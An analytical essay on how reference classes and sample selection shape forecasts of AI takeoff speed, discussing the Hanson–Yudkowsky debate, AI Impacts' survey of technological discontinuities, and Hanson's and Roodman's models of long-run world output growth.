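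Yudkowsky responded with an invented dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). Plato argues that waking comes from sleeping, so life must come from death. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't light itself again the next day. Each can accuse the other of ignoring the outside view, but they can't show which similarity matters.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky called this *reference class tennis*. He agreed that the outside view works well for some problems. Japanese students in one study expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they had finished similar tasks in the past. In cases like these, the new task is about as similar to the past ones as they are to each other, so past results are a good guide to the next one.

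Yudkowsky didn't think that farming, industry and a self-improving AI belonged in the same reference class. Other people had chosen different classes. For example, taw, a user of the forum Less Wrong, put AI among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw claimed had a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky himself would have chosen the origin of life and the start of human design. He complained that, whatever happened, someone could say afterwards which class the event had resembled.

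He preferred what he called the *weak inside view*, which means reasoning from causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the evidence is lopsided. His example was Moore's law, the exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produce that trend by thinking at human speed. If minds running a million times faster replaced them, progress ought to speed up, and extending the old trend would ignore what produced it. He would not name a new doubling time.

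Hanson denied that his comparisons were superficial. Every comparison leaves out some details, and which ones matter depends on the purpose, so no set of features is "deep" in itself. We need a hammer's length and head mass to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to judge it as wall decoration. People can invent new theories far too easily, he argued, so they should test them on familiar problems before applying them to remote ones. Hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking the concepts of growth economics against data and against each other, while Yudkowsky's concepts of optimisation and recursion had no such record. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson described his three growth jumps as a "useful if weak" guide and denied ever claiming that there was one true analogy.

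Yudkowsky answered that old data can fit several theories equally well. Transistor counts might depend on calendar time, rising investment, or how much thinking researchers do, and these theories give different predictions only once the researchers themselves speed up. He also questioned whether Hanson was applying his own standard evenly. Hanson had cited a paper in which he adapted a simple growth model to machine workers, and Yudkowsky noted that the model made these workers cheaper over time but never faster than humans. He asked how many new assumptions someone could add before a tested model became an untested one. Hanson replied that economists usually combine the number, speed and training of workers into one quantity of labour, but he agreed that a model could reasonably treat speed separately in research.

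Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about the outside view's authority. The experiments that support the outside view involve essays and Christmas shopping, and they provide very little support for applying it to a class of three vast and dissimilar events. Hanson was right, though, that a causal story can be as much a matter of taste as a reference class. Yudkowsky's class of new ways to produce designs comes from his own theory. He also admitted that he struggled to think of a historical case in which causal reasoning and an extrapolated trend conflicted, so he had no track record to offer for his method. When he asked how Hanson's approach could have foreseen human intelligence, Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence.

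Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views were closer than the tone of their debate suggests. Both thought long-run trends were suggestive, but not strongly so. Hanson saw a 25% to 50% chance that his series would not continue, and he too expected explosive growth. By his account, they disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of that below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Whose predictions have fared better since then is a separate question.

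### Rules for choosing

The most natural rule is to include only cases that share a cause with the event. This rule explains why the builder's own kitchens matter more than a stranger's, and it is the basis of the objection to Crawford's class. But applying it to takeoff requires knowing what will drive takeoff and what drove the precedents. Hanson attributes his three jumps mainly to better ways of sharing innovations, but also says that economists don't know precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose. Yudkowsky pointed out that choosing a class by its causes already means taking an inside view. That seems acceptable, as long as the forecaster doesn't then present the class as independent support for the same causal story.

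A forecaster could instead prefer the class with the most cases, since small classes are unreliable. If the true frequency of sudden cases were only 37%, three out of three would still be sudden about one time in twenty. For twenty out of twenty to be equally likely, the true frequency would have to be about 86%. These calculations also assume that the cases are independent, but farming helped make industry possible.

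In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies* on Less Wrong, Holtz objected that growth-mode forecasts rest on just two transitions, and that calling them "phase shifts" suggests a law that nobody has established. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will continue either, so any forecast of future transitions needs some model. Erdil is right, but two transitions do little to constrain that model. Hanson expected the next speed-up to be about as large as the last two. Someone could just as well assume that the factors will keep falling, as they did from 250 for farming to 60 for industry, which would make the next one about 14. World output would then double about once a year rather than every few weeks. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson also called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

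Enlarging a reference class usually means including less similar cases. The class of predictions of a new world is enormous, but it is mostly evidence about how people form beliefs about the future. Its 0% success rate also depends on which predictions are included. For example, including an eighteenth-century prediction that steam would remake the world would add a success.

Choosing a membership rule before looking at outcomes guards against some hindsight bias. Suppose a forecaster decides to include every invention that made it easier to think or share ideas. The class would then include writing and computers, which Hanson lists among the great innovations that left the growth rate of their era basically unchanged. Someone who started from the growth jumps would leave them out. But everyone who writes such a rule already knows how history turned out, and that can influence what they count.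 Counting language as an invention, for example, adds the arrival of humans as a success and raises the frequency of growth jumps in the class. A rule can also be safe from hindsight and still be useless, such as one that includes every technology whose name begins with A.

The remaining option is to use several classes and weight them. In a hypothetical example, the question is whether world output will grow by at least 30% in some year within a decade of the arrival of AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks.

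| Class | Chance implied | Weight, forecaster A | Weight, forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth modes | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Adoption of technologies | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Technical performance | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Human evolution | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| **Weighted chance** | | **39%** | **18%** |

The forecasters agree about every class but still differ by a factor of two, so their dispute has moved from the choice of class to the weights. The classes also overlap. The steam engine appears in the history of adoption, in technical records and in the shift to industrial growth, so weighting these classes as independent evidence counts some of the same evidence more than once.

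Dropping one class at a time and rescaling the remaining weights shows how much each forecast depends on any single class. Without growth modes, forecaster A's chance falls from 39% to 18%, while B's falls only from 18% to 13%. A's forecast therefore depends heavily on a class with between two and four members, and A should say so.

Forecasters can weight reference classes better if they first split the question, because the classes record different things. Performance records suit estimates of how fast AI improves, and adoption records suit the parts of deployment that still depend on people and construction. Growth modes show how large the world economy's past accelerations were. None of these classes covers the step in which AI takes over its own research, so forecasters have to reason about that step from how it would work.

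## Collecting cases without picking the fast ones

After choosing a reference class, we still have to decide which of its members to count, and the fast ones are the easiest to remember. According to Grace, the tallest known structures took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Egyptian builders then put up the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, and later pyramids reached 146.5 metres within about a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. A writer could accurately cite this record as a precedent for explosive progress or for stagnation, depending on whether they chose the century of the pyramids or the four millennia after it.

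### The charge against fast takeoff

Any long record of progress contains a few rapid episodes. If someone collects only these and leaves out the years in between, rapid change will look normal, however rare it is. Checking each example won't reveal the problem, because all of them really happened.

Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, argued along these lines against an essay by Lukas Gloor that drew on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One of Gloor's most striking examples was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and became superhuman at each in less than 24 hours. Vinding replied that the 24 hours covered only the last step, after decades of hardware development and years of work on the algorithm by many people.

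AlphaZero's lead over earlier programs also varied a lot from game to game. Vinding gives the results of three 100-game matches, which can be converted into Elo points, the usual scale for chess ratings.

| Game | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Approximate lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% | 100 |
| Go | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 70 |
| Shogi | 90 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 400 |

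For comparison, a human beginner has a chess rating of around 800, and the best human rating Vinding cites is 2882. The chess opponent was also a year-old version of Stockfish, running on hardware that one of its developers thought less than ideal. Anyone who wanted a dramatic example would choose shogi.

Computer chess is another slow case. According to Vinding, computers could beat a beginner in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, after more than four decades of work and a millionfold increase in computing power. He also pointed out that economic growth stayed fairly stable, and even declined a little, while computing power grew exponentially.

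Hanson raised a related objection to *Superintelligence*. One of Bostrom's diagrams shows a single AI project rising past the levels marked for human and civilisation-wide ability, which stay flat. Hanson inferred that the project must not be sharing its innovations and that everyone else's tools were barely improving. Leaving out other people's progress makes one project's lead look larger than it would otherwise.

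*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* applies the charge to forecasts based on AI revenue. Anyone could extend a few years of very fast growth at a company like Tesla until the company made up the whole world economy. In a made-up example, a company with sales of \$100 billion that grows 50% a year would overtake a \$100 trillion world economy growing 3% a year in about 18 years. We don't expect this to happen because we know roughly what would stop it.

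The charge of hand-picking fast cases works well against AlphaZero as an example of sudden invention, but less well against the rest of Gloor's essay. Gloor also observed that technology took little more than ten thousand years to go from farming to space shuttles, while evolution took a few million to turn our ape-like ancestors into early hominids. Ten thousand years is too long to count as a hand-picked burst. He acknowledged that going from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within a year would violate long-standing trends, but argued that changes in the underlying process had broken such trends before.

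### Slow examples can be selective too

Vinding's own examples are open to the same charge. He wrote that most machines and energy technologies already run at 15% to 40% of their maximum physical efficiency. A machine at 15% can double its efficiency 2.7 times before reaching the limit, and one at 40% only 1.3 times. But a list of engines and power stations would leave out the millionfold increase in computing power that he cites for chess, which amounts to about 20 doublings.

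He includes them because growth may depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve. If so, the slow technologies matter more than the fast ones. But that is a causal argument, and a forecaster who relies on it should say so instead of presenting engines as typical. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* similarly allows that something could replace silicon chips and speed up growth, but treats this as a weak reason to expect faster growth, given recent trends and the limits to computation.

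Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who described Intel as a self-improving superintelligence because of the feedback loop in chip design. But Naam noted that Intel's percentage growth had slowed over time, as had Google's. Both companies were already enormous when he chose them, and he said that larger companies typically grow more slowly. A sample that followed every chip company from its founding would include some years of much faster growth and many bankruptcies. Vinding also concedes that the growth rate of the world economy has risen rapidly in the past.

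Research productivity raises the same issue. Drug and agricultural research, which the Global Priorities Institute summary of Thorstad's paper also cites, show that returns can diminish. Estimating how often this happens requires also counting the fields where returns held up.

Slow trends can also end soon after someone cites them. In 2018, Vinding listed meaningful conversation among the things computers still couldn't manage after decades of research, but they could do it within a few years.

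### Finding a straight line afterwards

People who expect a fast takeoff counter that, whatever happens, someone can later find a measure, a group of cases or a period that makes it look like steady progress.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, seemed to appear suddenly when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, but progress inside the company may well have been gradual. One reader of the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate readily believed this, but pointed out that seeing it that way required narrowing the view to one rating scale, one game, one company, and about four of the 54 years that people had spent on computer Go.

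The boundaries of a field are just as flexible. Some defenders of gradual progress say that big jumps happen mainly in uncrowded fields, where few people are competing. Few people were working on aeroplanes when the Wright brothers flew, but the field of flight was fairly crowded if it includes balloons and airships. Someone who draws the boundary after the event can class the field as crowded or uncrowded, whichever fits the theory.

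Even an extreme takeoff looks smooth at a fine enough scale. Suppose an AI's capability rises a thousandfold in 30 days, at a constant rate. Daily measurements would show steady growth of 26% a day, while yearly measurements would show a single thousandfold jump. A smooth curve at some scale is therefore compatible with nearly any speed of takeoff.

Trying many combinations of measure, group and period makes an accidental fit likely. Five measures, four groups and five periods give 100 series. If the series were independent and each had a 5% chance of looking straight by accident, the chance of finding at least one straight series would be 99.4%. Real series overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Someone looking for a jump can search the same combinations.

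A defender of historical patterns answered this criticism by saying that he was describing what usually happens, not a law without exceptions. That is reasonable if the cases behind "usually" weren't chosen because they were smooth. A straight line is also much better evidence if it correctly predicted the next result.

### How AI Impacts counted jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, counts jumps across a set of technologies rather than only giving examples. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, its researchers first collected around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. They then looked for data and dropped measures that seemed contrived, such as the number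 of live fish in Times Square. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. The survey ended with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

The researchers measured jumps in years ahead of the earlier trend, as with the telegraph cable. If $x_0$ is the previous data point, $x_1$ the new one, $\Delta t$ the time between them and $r$ the earlier progress per year, a linear trend gives

$$J = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - \Delta t$$

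In their example, a measure had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now reaches 800. The extra 200 units represent 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential growth at a yearly rate $g$, the formula becomes

$$J = \frac{\ln(x_1/x_0)}{\ln(1+g)} - \Delta t$$

If the 2 units a year had instead been the start of exponential growth of 0.33% a year, the same rise would be a jump of about 81 years. Subtracting the elapsed time means a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress doesn't count as a jump.

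Estimating the earlier rate required judgement. The researchers averaged the rate between two earlier data points, which they chose to suit the apparent shape of the trend. They usually treated trends as linear or exponential, favoured exponential when unsure, and didn't search for better-fitting curves. They reconsidered the trend at each new data point. If progress seemed to have sped up permanently, they started a new trend at the third point, so that one jump didn't immediately raise expectations for the next.

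Drawing the trend line only from data that predates a possible jump is a useful safeguard. Two readers of the survey disagreed about a graph of the cost of reaching orbit. One saw no significant jump, while the other thought SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket was about 15 years ahead of trend. The second reader suspected the trend line was misleading because it came from hypothetical future rockets.

Many of the earlier trends were sparse or noisy, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. Jumps that did are called "robust" in the survey and "clear" here.

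| | Ten years or more | A century or more | Clear, ten years or more | Clear, a century or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The ten events in the last column were these:

| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 years |
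| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 years |
| Second working Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 years |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 years |
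| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

Ten events produced 14 jumps because some appear in more than one trend. The Pyramid of Djoser counts in three measures of height, the *Great Eastern* in two measures of ship size, and the 1919 flight in both passenger travel and military transport. Four of the ten events involve crossing the Atlantic quickly. Without the three Atlantic trends, the share of trends with a clear century-sized jump falls from 32% (12 of 38) to 26% (9 of 35).

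Some famous advances did not jump even ten years ahead of the previous trend. AI Impacts found no jump that large in syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, in the performance of particle accelerators, or in either of the two AI trends. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend, although that trend covered just two years. The best chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that, as Grace remarks, a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. Two trends are far too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth.

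### Where the jumps were

Most of the jumps were in what the survey calls product features, which are desirable qualities, such as a ship's size or a building's height, that aren't the product's main purpose. The 16 trends of this kind had 73 of the 88 jumps, or 4.6 each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Six trends tracked something closer to a product's main purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. Those six had two jumps in total, both smaller than a century of progress.

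A feature can improve suddenly because someone sacrifices everything else for it. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record Grace knew of was around one mile. But its shells were small, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The German army wanted it to frighten Parisians, and a similar gun might have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. A benchmark score could jump in the same way if a developer put a lot of resources into one narrow skill, without making the system correspondingly more useful.

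Counting jumps can also miss changes in the rate of progress that matter more for takeoff. The land-speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year until around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, then by 164 miles per hour each year. Yet measured against one straight line through all the records, the series contains no ten-year jump. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

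Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed speed fairly sharply at least once, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump often signals faster progress to come, and a forecaster who treats it as a one-off gain will underestimate what follows.

### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of baseline

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships, which had recently been close to the record for all ships. Measured against an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years early. Fivefold growth over 400 years implies that ships had been growing by about 0.4% a year.

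The warships' growth looked closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that trend, the same data put the *Great Eastern* only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size.

The small number is partly a result of the formula. On a simple hyperbola, size is proportional to $1/(T-t)$, where $T$ is the date at which the curve goes to infinity. A ship $k$ times as large as the current trend is then early by

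$$J = (T-t)\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

If a hyperbolic trend in ship size reaches infinity in 12 years, a ship five times the trend size is 9.6 years early, and one fifty times the trend size is 11.8 years early. No ship, however large, could be more than 12 years early. Counting years of progress therefore barely distinguishes a large ship from an impossibly large one when the trend is close to its infinite date.

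Fitting the hyperbola also removes every jump of ten years or more from the Royal Navy's own record. Using the usual linear or exponential trends, the survey found 11 such jumps in tonnage and 6 in displacement. If the survey's total of 88 includes all 17, as it appears to, nearly a fifth of the total depends on the choice of curve for one navy's ships.

The hyperbolic curve that makes the *Great Eastern* unsurprising also predicts unlimited growth within about a decade, so a smooth fit is not evidence that progress is slow. Someone who expected the exponential trend to continue would have been astonished by the ship but right to expect nothing much larger soon. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

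### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

Nuclear weapons are a more robust example. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. An early atomic bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. On those rounded figures, the bomb was about 5,600 years ahead of an exponential trend and about three million years ahead of a linear one. AI Impacts gives around 7,000 years. The estimate depends enormously on the curve, but the jump is vast in all three cases.

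The jump may disappear when measured by cost. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to produce an explosion than conventional bombs, though it calls the evidence weak. One critic complained that measuring by cost hides what mattered about the bomb, since the energy available from a small mass of material shaped strategy after the war.

The critic is right about strategy, because an aircraft can carry only a limited weight. But a finance ministry choosing between weapons in 1945 would have had good reason to care about cost.

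The bomb also combined several conditions that may be rare together. Grace lists a newly discovered source of energy, a chain reaction that needs a critical mass of material, and a project that cost about \$23 billion in 2018 dollars. Most inventions are barely useful at first, but the first atomic bombs were devastating. One researcher partly attributed this to the scarcity of nuclear material, which made it wasteful to build a poor prototype and improve it. A critic thought the physics alone explained it, since even the crude bomb dropped on Hiroshima was far more powerful than any conventional one.

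### How 32% becomes 1%

The survey's rates for clear jumps of a century or more can be stated in several ways, and they answer different questions.

| Rate in the survey | Figure | Naive chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one such jump | 32% | Can't be calculated without the length of the records |
| New data points that were such jumps | 1.4% | 13%, with one data point a year |
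| Jumps per trend per year, averaged across trends | 0.1% | 1% |
| Jumps per year, with all years pooled | About 0.02% | 0.2% |

The 13% is $1 - 0.986^{10}$ and the 1% is $1 - 0.999^{10}$. Someone could make jumps sound common by saying that nearly a third of technologies have had one, or rare by saying that they happen once in a thousand years. The two figures are compatible, because at 0.1% a year, a record about 385 years long would have a 32% chance of containing a jump.

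The gap between 13% and 1% arises because most of the records are sparse. Dividing 1.4% by 0.1% suggests that a typical trend had a new data point about every 14 years. Counting each year of AI data as one such point assumes that a jump is as likely in one year of AI progress as in 14 years of progress in an older technology. With monthly data, the same method would give an 82% chance over the decade, even though measuring more often doesn't make a jump more likely.

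The yearly rate is therefore the safer default for a question about a calendar decade. The rate per data point deserves more weight if jumps come from trying something new and each data point is a separate attempt. A field that tries many designs a year should then have more jumps per year than shipbuilding did. The forecaster would also need to count only new designs as attempts, and so leave out monthly scores for minor updates of one system.

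The two yearly rates differ because of how they treat long records. Suppose one technology has a single jump in 100 years and another has one in 4,000. Their rates are 1% and 0.025%, which average 0.51%. Pooling them gives two jumps in 4,100 years, or 0.05%. AI Impacts warns that its pooled figure depends heavily on how many thousands of years with poor early data it includes.

On average, 14% of a trend's total progress came in clear century-sized jumps. That makes 14% a more natural starting point than 1% per decade for estimating the chance that AI will pass a given level of ability during such a jump, whenever that happens. But the 14% figure is still an average over trends that people suggested because they seemed to contain jumps.

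These rates are all hard to apply to a technology that improves much faster than ships or bridges. At 2% growth a year, a century of progress is a factor of about 7. If a quantity doubles every year, it is a factor of about $10^{30}$, which is unlikely to happen in one step. A sevenfold jump in that quantity would be less than three years of progress and wouldn't be counted in the survey. Forecasters studying a fast-moving measure should report the size of a jump as a multiple as well as in years.

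### How much selection could inflate the rate

AI Impacts says its sample is likely to be heavily skewed towards large jumps, because its researchers were looking for them. It therefore describes the rate as an upper bound for similar technologies, but a loose one, because some records cover only short periods and may have missed jumps. After the survey, Grace thought jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. One reader had remembered the survey as showing that jumps barely happen, and was surprised by the number on rereading it.

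A simple calculation shows how large the skew could be. Let $p$ be the true share of technologies with a clear century-sized jump, and suppose that those with a jump were $k$ times as likely to enter the survey as those without. The survey had 12 trends with such a jump and 26 without, so

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{k} \times \frac{12}{26}$$

| How much likelier a trend with a jump was to be included | True share with a jump |
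|---|---|
| Equally likely | 32% |
| 3 times | 13% |
| 9 times | 5% |

Nobody knows $k$. It is probably well above 1, since the researchers searched for abrupt graphs and paid people for suggestions, but the survey has no data that could distinguish 3 from 9. The calculation also ignores chance variation, which is considerable because there are only 38 trends and they partly overlap.

### A sample chosen before the results

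A random sample would remove most of this uncertainty, and Grace lists it among the questions still to answer. The sample would have to come from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as an engineering encyclopaedia from 1900. A forecaster could draw 50 technologies from it at random and follow each until 2000. Airships would stay in the sample after people largely abandoned them, and so would inventions that never found a market.

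The forecaster should also fix the rules before collecting the data. For each technology, they could choose the quality that buyers in 1900 cared about most, then calculate the trend at each date using only data from before it. A second person could look at each graph without its labels and judge whether it shows a clear jump, so that knowing a graph is about the atomic bomb doesn't influence the answer. If an exponential and a hyperbola fit the data about equally well, the forecaster should report the results for both, as the *Great Eastern* shows.

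Some technologies will have no usable records, and omitting them without saying so would reintroduce selection bias. Suppose 20 of the 50 have no data and 2 of the remaining 30 had a clear century-sized jump. Counting only those 30 gives an estimate of 7%, but the true share would be 4% if none of the missing technologies had jumped and 44% if all of them had. The problem is worse for older technologies, because AI Impacts' researchers found sources from before about 1700 or 1800 vague and often contradictory. Databases of technology costs spare the forecaster much of this work, but they may underrepresent inventions that failed early.

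The sample also needs to be fairly large. Fifty technologies over a century provide 5,000 technology-years, in which we'd expect five clear century-sized jumps if the rate is 0.1% a year, but only one if it is 0.02%. With ten technologies, we'd expect one jump or none, so we could hardly tell those rates apart.

Most arguments about takeoff rely on a handful of examples chosen without a sampling rule. A reader can still test them by asking how a slow case could have made the list. A list limited to famous breakthroughs would exclude a technology that improved by 2% a year for a century. A reader can test a list of slowdowns the same way, by checking whether it includes a technology like computer chips, which kept improving quickly for decades.

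## Choosing the period in the history of world output

There is only one world economy, so a forecaster using the history of world output cannot add more cases to the sample, as one studying inventions can. The main choice left is which years to use, and different years support opposite forecasts.

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) puts world output at \$1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, \$741 billion in 1820 and \$73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. His figures for output per person come mainly from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Vinding has argued, in a passage quoted in a comment on *Hyperbolic growth*, that output grew by about 6% in 1965 and has doubled three times since. If the third doubling ended in 2019, output in 1965 was about \$9.2 trillion. These figures, together with Roodman's estimate of roughly \$50 trillion for 2007, give the following growth rates.

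| Period | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 1820 | 0.052% | 1,300 years |
| 1820 to 1965 | 1.75% | 40 years |
| 1965 alone | About 6% | 12 years |
| 1965 to 2019 | 3.9% | 18 years |
| 2007 to 2019 | 3.3% | 21–22 years |

The growth rate of world output has risen about sixtyfold since 10,000 BC but has nearly halved since 1965. Someone who looks at the longer period may therefore expect growth to rise again, while someone who looks only at the years since 1965 may expect it to keep falling. The latest rate is still almost twice the average for 1820 to 1965, so growth is slow only by comparison with the post-war peak.

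### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. If $x$ is the output of an older growth mode and $y$ that of a newer one, total output is

$$(x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

When $a = 1$, total output is the sum of the two outputs. A higher $a$ makes the switch between modes sharper, and an $a$ close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit gave a sharp switch to farming and a slow one to industry.

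| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140 times |

Hanson extrapolated to a third transition by assuming that it would speed up growth about as much as each of the last two did. Dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by the earlier speed-ups of 250 and 140 gives new doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The speed-up from brains to hunting gives a similar 2.1 weeks, though brain size isn't economic output.

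The close agreement is less impressive than it looks, because nobody has observed world output doubling in 6.3 years. Hanson inferred that rate from a transition that his formula treats as half finished in 2020. The formula implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but on Roodman's figures it only doubled. Part of the gap arises because Hanson used DeLong's series, which includes an allowance for better and more varied goods, while *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) omits this allowance. Adding it to Roodman's figures at the same yearly rate raises growth to about 2.3-fold, which is still below the 2.7-fold that the formula implies.

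Hanson also tried adding four exponentials. This fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and put the current doubling time at 15 years. His 2008 article used that figure, which is why its speed-up for industry was 60 rather than 140. The past speed-ups then imply that the next doubling time will be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. A small change in how the modes combine therefore changes the estimate from about two weeks to a range from less than three weeks to four years.

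The date of the next transition is even less certain. If industry adds as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting doublings slightly differently moves these dates to 2067 and 2075. Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900. The simple sum forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model forecast only 22-fold because in it industry took over forty years later. He concluded that timing estimates are less reliable than estimates of growth rates. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

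Hanson suggested spotting a new growth mode early by looking for something small that already grows at the new rate. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. But an observer in 1750 would have had many other fast-growing things to choose from, and Hanson says such processes almost always slow down as they run into the limits of the wider economy.

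### Roodman's hyperbola

Roodman fitted a single curve to the whole record instead of a series of modes. In its simplest form, output $y$ grows according to

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B}$$

This is Ord's equation with $r = 1 + B$, so growth is exponential when $B$ is zero and hyperbolic when $B$ is positive. The growth rate is $s\,y^B$, and the hyperbola reaches infinity at the date $t_c$:

$$y(t) = \left[sB(t_c - t)\right]^{-1/B}$$

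Roodman's full model adds depreciation and random shocks, such as plagues and wars. His preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. According to Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance that output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

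Roodman explains the acceleration by imagining an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to add one unit to each input. Twice as much labour, capital and skill doubles output, and twice as much technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input, which triples them all from 2 to 6. Output then rises ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation, because the larger economy had more to invest.

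He doesn't believe output will become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread, and energy and natural resources are limited. He reads the result as a sign that growth is unstable and could lead to either an enormous boom or a collapse. Even so, the fitted model puts the chance of no eventual explosion at about 1 in $10^{69}$. That number assumes the model is correct, and nobody should be nearly that confident in a model of 12,000 years of history.

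The period also affects the date.

| Data used | Estimate of $B$ | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million BC to 2019, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1 million BC to 2019, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BC to 2019, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| 10,000 BC to 2000, every ten years after 1950 | 0.60 | 2031 |

Dropping the first 99% of the record moves the projected date of infinite output by only six years, from 2041 to 2047, while dropping the last 19 years moves it by 16. The date was 31 years away with data up to 2000 and still 28 years away with data up to 2019. Because it receded almost as fast as time passed, anyone relying on the forecast needs a good explanation for the recent data.

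The curve also fits poorly around the most important events. For each date, Roodman simulated many possible histories from the earlier data. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, so the nineteenth century broke with the past more sharply than the model predicted. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the simulations. Without shocks, the preferred estimate implies growth of 6% to 7% in 2019, about twice the actual rate. Hanson's best hyperbola fit even worse. Its average error was 10%, and it predicted infinite output in 2004.

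### Weak early data and a single break

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel doubted that growth had been accelerating all along. He argued that the early data are too weak to show it, and that a single break around the Industrial Revolution could also explain the record.

Estimates of early world output are very uncertain. One set of error ranges that Roodman used narrows from ±100% in 10,000 BC to ±75% in AD 1 and ±25% in 1700. In the series that AI Impacts used for Christiano's test, output roughly doubled between AD 1 and 1200. If output in AD 1 was 75% higher than the estimate, the doubling time over that period was around 6,000 years. If it was 75% lower, the doubling time was about 400 years. With errors this large, nobody can say whether growth was faster in the first millennium AD than in the one before.

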